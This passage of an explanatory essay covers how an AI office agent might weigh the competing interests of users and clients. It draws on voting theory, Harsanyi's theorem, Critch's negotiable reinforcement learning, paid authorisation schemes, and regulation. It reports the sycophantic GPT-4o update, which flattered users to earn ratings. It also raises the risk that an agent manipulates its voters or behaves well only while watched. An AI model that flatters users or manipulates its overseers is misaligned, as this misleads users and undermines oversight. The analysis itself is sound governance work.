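| A | 0.875 | 0.275 | 2.025 | 0.211 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.825 | 0.625 | 2.275 | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.615 | 0.735 | 1.965 | 0.278 | 0.615 |
| D | 0.455 | 0.895 | 1.805 | 0.185 | 0.455 |
| E | 0.565 | 0.685 | 1.815 | 0.219 | 0.565 |

A majority vote picks A, which both users like best, although the client values it at only 0.275. Choosing the option with the highest sum, product or minimum of the three utilities gives B, which the client values at 0.625. Moving from A to B lowers each user's utility by 0.05 and raises the client's by 0.35, but the result of a vote depends only on how many people gain or lose.

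The other three rules diverge as the group grows. If more users who also want a weight of 0.9 join, the sum switches to A at eight users and the product at fourteen. The worst-off rule still selects B however many join.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses it into a single theorem about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function, and that society does the same with a utility function of its own. A third premise, called a Pareto condition, connects society's ranking to the individual ones. It comes in three strengths:

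| Condition | What follows |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society | Society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant; some coefficients may be negative |
| Also, if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society | No coefficient is negative |
| Also, if at least one of those people finds it strictly better, so does society | Every coefficient is positive |

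The first condition means that society's utility can depend only on the individual utilities, because everyone is indifferent between two lotteries that give each person the same utility. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and so is society's. The function that turns individual utilities into society's utility therefore always maps halfway points to halfway points, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant.

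Anyone who prefers the worst-off rule therefore has to reject a premise. Suppose the agent can finish only one of two employees' jobs today, and each employee has a utility of 1 if it does theirs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst-off rule ranks the two choices as equally bad. But it ranks a coin toss above both, because the toss gives each employee an expected utility of 0.5. Society's ranking of lotteries then can't come from averaging a utility function, because the average for a toss between two equally good options is no higher than the utility of either one. Many people think the toss is fairer, and for them this premise is the weak point of the theorem.

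The premises don't determine what the coefficients should be. If the company counts the client's utility ten times as much as a user's, D has the highest sum, and if it counts it a tenth as much, A does. Both choices satisfy even the strongest Pareto condition. The coefficients also have no meaning apart from the scales of the utilities, since multiplying the client's utility by ten and dividing its coefficient by ten leaves the sum unchanged.

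Even with the scales settled, the coefficients are unique only if each person cares about something to which everyone else is indifferent. The two users want exactly the same things from the agent, so society's ranking depends only on the sum of their coefficients. Giving each user a coefficient of 1 produces the same ranking as giving one user 2 and the other 0.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem isn't really about utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, explain that utilitarians want to add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from preferences among gambles. A person who hates risk might prefer four finished jobs for certain to an even chance of ten or none, even if each finished job benefits them equally. Their utility function would then understate what the later jobs are worth to them.

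Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a partial reply. They start with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, and assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the welfare numbers must then also represent people's preferences among lotteries, so any other observer who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers. They admit this doesn't show that everyone should count equally.

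### Welfare functions and comparing people

A welfare function turns everybody's utilities into a single number. The Nash welfare function multiplies them:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_n

The product of the parties' utilities responds to proportional changes, so maximising it favours people who have little. Moving from A to B multiplies the client's utility by 2.27 and each user's by 0.94, which roughly doubles the product.

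The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones at least as much weight:

W = ω₁u₍₁₎ + ω₂u₍₂₎ + … + ω_nu₍n₎, with ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ … ≥ ω_n ≥ 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility. Equal values of ω give the same ranking as the sum, and setting every ω except ω₁ to zero gives the worst-off rule. With ω₁ = 0.6, ω₂ = 0.3 and ω₃ = 0.1, policy B scores 0.705, C scores 0.627 and A scores 0.515. A company can adjust ω to choose how strongly to protect whoever does worst without ignoring everyone else.

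All these functions assume that a utility of 0.6 means something comparable for different people. The table assumes this by scoring everyone on the same two objectives with weights that add up to 1. But a person's preferences among lotteries stay the same if someone multiplies their utility function by a positive number or adds a constant to it, so observing their choices can't establish the right scale. Changing only the client's scale can change the decision:

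| Rule | Change to the client's utilities | New choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Multiply by less than 0.28 | A |
| Sum | Multiply by more than 2.75 | D |
| Product | Add 3 | A |
| Worst-off | Subtract 0.02 | C |

Adding a constant to one party's utilities does not change which option has the highest sum, but multiplying them by a positive constant can. The reverse is true of the product. The worst-off rule has the narrowest margin, since B's lowest utility is only 0.01 higher than C's.

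In John Nash's original theory of bargaining, the zero point for each party is the utility they would get without an agreement, and the rule multiplies the parties' gains above that point. Having no office agent would mean no finished work and no risk from the agent, which is worth 0.1 to a user and 0.9 to the client. Even D gives the client only 0.895. By this standard, the client gains from none of the policies and has no reason to agree to any of them without something in return, such as a lower fee.

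A common way to avoid choosing a scale by hand is to score each person's favourite policy 1 and their least favourite 0. B still wins, with a total of 2.33 against 2.00 for A. But this method treats someone who faces a minor inconvenience as having as much at stake as someone who could lose their medical privacy. Adding a terrible policy to the list also changes the scales, which may change the choice among the other policies.

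### What voting theory adds

Voting avoids these comparisons because it uses only each person's ranking of the options, but impossibility results limit what any voting rule can achieve. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all four of these conditions: it works for every set of individual rankings; it ranks one option above another whenever everybody does; its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking always prevails. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a voting rule involves no chance, allows any ranking and can select any of three or more options, then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

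Majority voting fails Arrow's conditions because it can go round in circles. Suppose the agent has three objectives and there are three policies:

| Policy | Task completion | Caution | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Three parties, each of which cares about only one objective, vote on options P, Q and R two at a time. P beats Q by two votes to one, Q beats R, and R beats P. If they vote first on P against Q and then put the winner against R, R wins. If they start with Q against R and then put the winner against P, P wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result.

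This can't happen when there are only two objectives and everyone uses a weighted sum. As a person's task weight rises, their preference between any two policies switches at most once. With an odd number of voters, the majority's ranking then matches that of the person with the median weight. If the agent follows the best policy for the median weight, nobody gains by lying about their own weight.

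The sum doesn't have this advantage. With six users at 0.9 and one client at 0.1, the average task weight is 0.786, and the agent picks B. If two users claim to care only about the task, the average rises to 0.814 and the agent switches to A. The median would be 0.9 in either case, so the users wouldn't need to lie, but the client's preferences wouldn't matter.

A hard limit can protect the client without asking anyone to report how much they care. If, before the vote, the company requires average caution of at least 0.5, A is ruled out and the users' next choice is B. Somebody still has to set the limit, and if that is also put to a vote involving several objectives, the impossibility results apply to that vote too.

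### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people who share an agent may disagree about how often it will make mistakes or what its sensors will detect. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what policy two such parties should give an agent before it starts work. He required the policy to be Pareto-optimal when each party judges it by their own beliefs. Such a policy must shift weight over time toward the party whose beliefs better predict the agent's observations.

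Call a party's coefficient in the sum its influence, *w*. The result follows in four steps:

1. The parties can choose between policies by chance, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of influences that add up to 1. E₁ is an average taken with the first party's probabilities, and E₂ with the second party's.
2. Each average is made up of one term for every observation the agent might make. For an observation *o*, the first party's term is P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o], where P₁(o) is the probability that party gave it.
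3. Once the agent has seen *o*, its later choices affect only the terms for *o*. It should therefore maximise w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].
4. Rescaling the two multipliers so that they add up to 1 gives the first party's new influence:

w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o))

Suppose both parties start with an influence of 0.5, and the agent observes something to which one party gave a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The first party's influence rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the other's falls to 0.25. A second observation of the same kind moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but it updates how much each party's wishes count instead of how likely a hypothesis is. If the parties share beliefs, their influence stays constant and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

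Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from an equal split. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed influence can't do this. If Alice's influence is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

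Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the arrangement to a $100 bet between two people on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year matters to them only because they bet on it, just as the colour of the cake matters only because the robot's policy settles a bet.

For the office agent, suppose one user and the client start with equal influence, which gives an average task weight of 0.5 and selects B. The user gives a week without complaints a probability of 0.9, and the client gives it 0.3. Suppose also that complaints don't change how either of them values the policies. The next weeks could go like this:

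| Events | User's influence | Client's influence | Average task weight | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B |
| One week without complaints | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | B |
| Two weeks without complaints | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | A |
| Complaints in the first week | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.20 | D |

### Whether the deal is fair, and whether it lasts

The argument for accepting such shifts is that both parties chose them. If they had insisted on fixed influence, each would have turned down something they expected to benefit from. Beforehand, the user and the client each expect, by their own probabilities, to end the first week with an influence of about 0.69.

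Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour, which weakens the argument. For any single probability that the cake looks red, at most one of them gains on average from the bet. Alice needs that probability to be at least two thirds to do as well as with half a cake, and Bob needs it to be at most one third. Their combined utility also falls from 40 to 30, whatever the colour. Whether the bet is an improvement therefore depends on whether to count a gain that exists only according to the beliefs of the person expecting it. A third party who has an opinion about the colour and wants to do well by both of them would split the cake.

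Predicting well is also a poor reason to give a person's wishes more weight. The user sees the agent every day, while the client may only hear about it after a leak, so the client could predict badly and still have far more to lose. An agent could learn from the user's better forecasts without changing how much either party's wishes count, but it would give up the gains that each party expected.

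Small differences in accuracy add up, so in the long run nearly all the influence goes to the party whose probabilities fit the observations better, even if both parties were badly wrong. A party that gives an event a probability of zero permanently loses all its influence if the event happens. Setting a minimum influence would prevent this. If the client's influence could never fall below 0.15, the average task weight would never exceed 0.78, and the agent would never switch to A. Judged by the parties' initial beliefs, the minimum could leave possible gains unused, but it protects the client from losing a bet with so much at stake.

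The other problem is that the losing party may want to leave. If the cake looks green, Alice gets nothing and would much rather have half. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, examined this in a small simulation where an agent moves across a grid with two kinds of goal, one for each party. The first party believes every move succeeds, while the second believes a fifth of moves fail and send the agent to a neighbouring square.

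In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. Each success multiplied the first party's influence, relative to the second's, by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards the first party's goal. When the agent was placed in a world where moves could fail, its first move failed, and the first party's influence fell to zero at once because that party had ruled out failure.

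Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations at each step, using the losing party's own beliefs, to estimate how that party would judge its prospects. It remained hopeful until the agent turned, when its estimate dropped sharply, but by then it had already lost most of its influence. These are only two runs of a simple game, but they show why a party might be content with the arrangement for some time and then suddenly want to end it.

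The office agent's client could withdraw its files, and after two weeks without complaints it would have a strong reason to, because policy A is worth 0.275 to the client, compared with 0.9 for having no agent. If the user can foresee this, the promise of greater influence is worth little from the start. The deal holds only if something binds the client, such as a contract with a notice period, or if the agent's policy never becomes worse for the client than leaving.

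Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality isn't enough for an acceptable agreement, since an agent that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal. The parties still have to bargain over their initial influence, and each may exaggerate how well it could do without a deal. They could also misstate their beliefs. The theory assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, if Alice learns that Bob has already seen the cake, she should change her mind about its colour instead of betting against him. The formula also gives more influence to whoever predicts what the agent observes, so a user can gain influence by keeping complaints out of the agent's records.

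### Paying to start or stop an agent

Some disputes are about whether an agent should run at all. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system in which the people an agent affects pay to authorise it or to halt it. Time is divided into periods. In each one, every verified person can spend from a limited budget of a special currency, which the agent itself can't hold. If contributions to one side are c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

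(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each, or 20 together, and one objector gives 36. The formula adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the sum, which gives the supporters (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector 6² = 36. The agent may run if the margin of 64 is large enough. The formula favours broad support because a person who gives four times as much only doubles their square root.

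The margin needed to start an agent is at least as large as the margin needed to keep it running. This stops the agent from switching on and off whenever opinion changes slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs a margin of 50 to start and 20 to continue, and that it starts with 64. In the next period, two more people object and give 1 each. Opposition rises to (6 + 1 + 1)² = 64 and the margin falls to 36, which is too low to start the agent but high enough to keep it running. If a third person also objects and gives 1, the margin falls to 19 and the agent stops. Supporters must also reach a minimum total, so that a handful of people can't authorise an agent that everyone else ignores.

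A larger margin of support gives the agent more computing power, but only up to a safety ceiling. Evaluators set this ceiling independently, and more support can't raise it. An agent that doesn't meet the certified safety conditions can't run, however much support it has. Chandra and colleagues suggest enforcing the decision with a signed licence that the computer chip checks. The agent stops when its computing budget runs out or the licence expires.

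If the agent runs, the system spends the contributions on computing and oversight. Otherwise it returns them to the contributors, with a bonus that rewards early payment. The company running the agent also puts up a bond, which it forfeits if adjudicators confirm that the agent did harm. The bond then goes to harmed people who had paid to halt the agent. A harmed client who never heard of the vote, or who trusted the agent and didn't object, would get nothing.

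Chandra and colleagues prove that support weighted in this way decides the outcome in the equilibria they consider, assuming that people know one another's valuations. They ran no experiments. Their system also depends on someone else to prevent fake identities and collusion. In the example, if the objector gives 12 units each to two friends and keeps 12, their combined support is (3 × √12)² = 108 from the same 36 units, more than the supporters' 100. Wealth also still matters, because a lone objector can match the five supporters by spending 100 units.

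The proposal suits a narrow class of agents. The affected people must form an identifiable community, harm must be reversible and grow with the agent's computing power, and outsiders must be able to verify what happened. An agent that allocates a city's electricity fits well. Chandra and colleagues exclude general-purpose chatbots, personal assistants and weapons. The office agent fits poorly, because it needs hardly any computing power to leak a file and nobody can undo the leak. The system also controls only whether and how much the agent runs, so the parties would still need another way to choose between A and B.

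The largest problem that Chandra and colleagues leave open is that the agent may influence the people who vote on it. It could persuade them, create the appearance of public support, or behave especially well while they form their opinions. The square roots increase the effect of small contributions from many people. If an agent talks five indifferent people into giving 0.25 each, 1.25 in total, support in the example rises from 100 to (10 + 2.5)² ≈ 156. Chandra and colleagues propose settling claims for harm by verified outcomes instead of opinions, and separating the people who operate the agent from those who govern it. They say these measures limit manipulation but do not solve the problem.

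### Asking the public

Developers of general-purpose models can't assemble everyone their models affect, so some of them survey the public. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Of these, 48% put curing diseases among their three greatest hopes, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. Such answers could help a developer decide which objectives to include, but not how to weight them, because respondents didn't have to say how much of one thing they would give up for another.

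OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with the rules in its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. It used the differences to identify possible changes to the rules and adopted some of them.

Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own, using an online platform called Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. About half of the values overlapped with those in Claude's constitution at the time. Participants broadly agreed on most statements, but their votes also showed two distinct groups of opinion.

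Surveys of this kind leave the method of combining answers to the developer. If 90% of participants want a chatbot to be more direct and 10% say this would harm them, counting votes favours the majority, while a rule that gives priority to the worst-off might favour the minority.

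## Rules for changing the weights of a running system

Suppose several clients complain that the office agent books their travel too late, and its manager wants to raise the task weight from 0.6 to 0.85. The agent would then switch from policy B to policy A, which raises task completion from 0.85 to 0.95 but cuts caution from 0.60 to 0.20. Even a manager who has the right to decide and has consulted everyone affected can make this change badly. Each of these conditions guards against a different mistake:

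| Condition | What it requires here | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason | The number of late bookings, and why they were late | The company changes the weight when the cause lies elsewhere |
| Evidence about every objective | Scores for A on caution as well as on the task | A gain on one objective hides a loss on another |
| Authority to decide | A named person who may lower caution | Anyone who can open the settings changes them |
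| A permitted range | Average caution of at least 0.5 | One decision removes a protection that others count on |
| A staged release | Internal jobs first, then a few clients | A mistake reaches everyone at once |
| Notice | Clients and staff hear about the change beforehand | People rely on checks that the agent no longer makes |
| A record | Old and new settings, scores, date and decision-maker | Nobody can tell which change caused a fault |
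| A way back | A stored copy of B that still works | The company finds a mistake but can't reverse it |

If bookings are late because the agent keeps asking about refundable tickets, the manager can approve those tickets in advance instead of changing the weight. The permitted range also rules out A, while a range for the weight, such as 0.5 to 0.9, would have allowed it.

The person who benefits from faster work shouldn't be the only one who checks its side effects. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). In a small company, the manager could propose a weight, a colleague who isn't responsible for late bookings could measure the agent's caution, and a director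 could decide.

The people who most need notice of a change are those who can't see it. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarms on the ward. A more accurate version of the first program can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. Similarly, a client's accounting program might pay for the office agent's bookings automatically because the agent used to ask before making expensive ones, even though the agent no longer asks.

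### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, without enough evidence about one objective. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. Engineers often test small adjustments separately and then combine them. The update discussed in the post combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

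One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made it more sycophantic.

An invented example shows how a signal can lose influence although nobody alters it. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

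0.4w > 0.2(1 − w)

or when *w* is above one third. A new signal with a weight of 0.2 passes its test. A second signal with the same scores and the same weight also passes if engineers test it alone. Together they have a weight of 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with the old version's. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

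OpenAI therefore had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its A/B tests measure, among other things, the share of thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn such ratings will tend to do well on that measure, so the tests were weak evidence that nothing else had got worse.

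The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to let hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes offer an early trial to users who wanted to give feedback. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too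 much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI had a reason for the update, the authority to make it, a small trial and a way to restore the old version, but it lacked evidence about an objective that the new signal was likely to harm. The episode is weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the weights. It also doesn't discredit user feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. And because OpenAI retrained the model, the case applies only indirectly to systems like Pinterest's, where staff can change a weight without retraining. Restoring the old version was quick, but it couldn't reverse decisions that people had made on the model's advice.

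### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review changes to an AI-enabled medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the manufacturer's application to market the device include a plan describing the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each. The guidance also deals with labelling, quality control and changes that still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

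The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version in 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*). It issued the current version on 18 August 2025. The guidance makes recommendations but creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

The office agent isn't a medical device, but the company could write a similar plan for it:

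| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intended changes | The manager may switch among policies B, C and D |
| Method | Score the new policy on both objectives with 1,000 saved jobs, then use it for 5% of jobs for two weeks; go back if average caution falls below 0.5 |
| Likely impact | Which clients the change affects, what could go wrong for them, and how the company would notice |

The manager could then move from B to C without asking anyone, if the tests went well. The proposed move to A would need a new review, because A isn't in the plan and its caution is only 0.20.

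A plan like this depends on good tests. If OpenAI had written one that allowed new feedback signals after good offline and A/B results, the sycophantic update would have met its conditions. A plan also doesn't cover objectives that its writers left out, such as confidentiality in this example.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most duties to providers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III). The provider of a high-risk system must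 show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

A change made after a system goes on the market is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system needs a new conformity assessment under *Article 43* of the Commission's text. If the deployer made the change, *Article 25* of the same text makes the deployer the provider, with all a provider's duties.

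The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Amendments in 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

These rules don't yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it delayed the main high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, without changing the core requirements. The regulation also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text of that article doesn't yet include the changes.

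Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that systems in service before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore don't have to reassess every old system, but they also have a reason to postpone improvements.

An agent that handles correspondence and bookings may well fall outside the high-risk rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Suppose instead that the developer sells a version for screening job applicants, which is high-risk, and that its conformity assessment covers only policy B. The company is the deployer, and its manager raises the task weight from 0.6 to 0.85.

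The change to policy A is unforeseen, and an agent that asks far less often may no longer meet the requirement for human oversight, so there is a strong case that the company has made a substantial modification and become the provider. The company would then have to assess the agent again before relying on it, and the developer would have to tell the company about known problems with A. Raising the weight only to 0.75 would leave the agent on B, so it would be hard to argue that the change affected compliance.

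The developer could avoid the problem by assessing A, B and D at the start and documenting when a deployer may switch. A change covered by that assessment is foreseen and so isn't a substantial modification, provided that A meets the requirements. For systems that keep learning, the Act also explicitly exempts changes that the provider planned in advance. *Recital 128* in the Commission's text describes these systems as automatically adapting how they work, so the exemption doesn't obviously cover a manager changing a setting.

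Schnurr considers a very similar case, in which a retailer changes the scoring weights of its hiring software and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, using controls the vendor supplied. These changes may alter the risks even though nobody has changed the code or training data. Schnurr treats the case as unresolved and asks the Commission for guidance with concrete examples. He also notes that the Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell its original provider. The think tank that published his paper received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strictly the EU treats updates.

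The American and European models differ in who checks a plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan together with the device. Under Article 43, providers of hiring systems and most other Annex III systems assess their own systems without an outside body. A company that became the provider by choosing policy A would therefore also judge whether A complied.

### How often to revise

Frequent revision corrects mistakes sooner, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's bound on the time between revisions implies that faster agents can need more frequent revision. But evidence about rare harms accumulates slowly. To be 95% confident that a policy leaks a file in fewer than one job in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 jobs without a leak. If the office agent does 100 jobs a day and the new policy handles a tenth of them, this takes 300 days. A company that revises the weights every month will never collect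 that much evidence about any setting unless it can use realistic test jobs.

Small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody reviews. Suppose the company requires a review only when the task weight changes by more than 0.05. The manager can raise the weight from 0.60 to 0.85 in five steps without a review, and the last step switches the agent to policy A. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that the check would add to the compliance burden. The office could make such a check with little effort by comparing each new setting with the last fully reviewed one.

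The company can check the agent's caution every day and rerun drift tests after every model update, but change the weights only when the evidence justifies it.

### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

One proposal is to let staff make an agent more cautious immediately but less cautious only after a review. The argument for it is that waiting for approval delays a booking, whereas a confidential file sent to a stranger can't be recovered. The rule also counters a company's tendency to hear more complaints about slowness than about hidden risks.

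For the office agent, moving from B to D leaves 45 more of each day's 100 jobs unfinished. If a leak is as bad as 1,000 delayed jobs, a day on D instead of B is worthwhile when it has more than a 4.5% chance of preventing one. A review that keeps the agent on D for ten days delays 450 jobs, so it needs more than a 45% chance of preventing a leak to be worthwhile. The slow half of the rule is much harder to justify than the fast half, unless reviews are short or the possible harm is very large. If the agent had been on B when the manager asked for A, a ten-day review would have delayed only about 100 jobs, and the threshold would have been 10%.

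The rule can also push an agent steadily towards excessive caution. A change made in an hour after a false alarm takes weeks to reverse, so busy managers will leave some of these changes in place. The company should set a date by which a named person must decide whether to keep each change and give a reason either way. This is safer than making every quick tightening expire automatically, which would solve the problem but could remove a protection while the danger remained. The company should also tighten by switching policies instead of retraining, because the models in Plaut's study regained little of their helpfulness after safety training.

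People can disagree about which changes count as tightening. Suppose an agent has weights of 0.5 on the task, 0.3 on caution and 0.2 on confidentiality. If an operator raises caution to 0.5 and shrinks the other two in proportion, the weight on confidentiality falls to 0.14. The GPT-4o update wouldn't have looked like a loosening, since it was meant to make better use of feedback. A company that adopts the rule has to classify a change by its measured effect on each protected objective, and treat a change with mixed effects as a loosening.

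European law only partly reflects the asymmetry. Schnurr notes that the Act's definition of substantial modification covers changes in either direction. That concept draws on the Commission's general guide to product rules, whose criteria include whether a change has created a different hazard or raised the level of risk. An agent that became so cautious that it rejected qualified applicants could still fail the Act's accuracy requirement.

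### Acting alone in an emergency

In an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone, so the company should decide in advance who may act alone and how far they may go. It could let any employee switch the office agent to policy D if it has already tested D, because a new setting invented during the emergency might have faults of its own. A client who suspects a leak could stop work only on their own files. The agent could also switch itself to D, but not back to B.

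Stopping an agent immediately can be unsafe. If it has cancelled a client's flight but hasn't yet booked the new one, stopping leaves the client without a flight. The emergency procedure should let the agent finish or reverse whatever it has started, unless that step is the source of the danger.

Some emergencies call for less caution. Suppose a storm strands 60 clients and the agent, which is on D, asks for approval before rebooking each one. Raising the task weight would speed up the rebooking, but would also make the agent less careful with confidential files. The employee on call could instead leave the weights unchanged and approve refundable bookings for those 60 clients, up to a fixed price, until the next morning. The agent would then protect everyone's files as carefully as before.

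Whoever acts alone should record what they did and why, and someone else should review it the next working day. If the same exception comes up every month, the company should stop treating it as an emergency and put it through the ordinary process.
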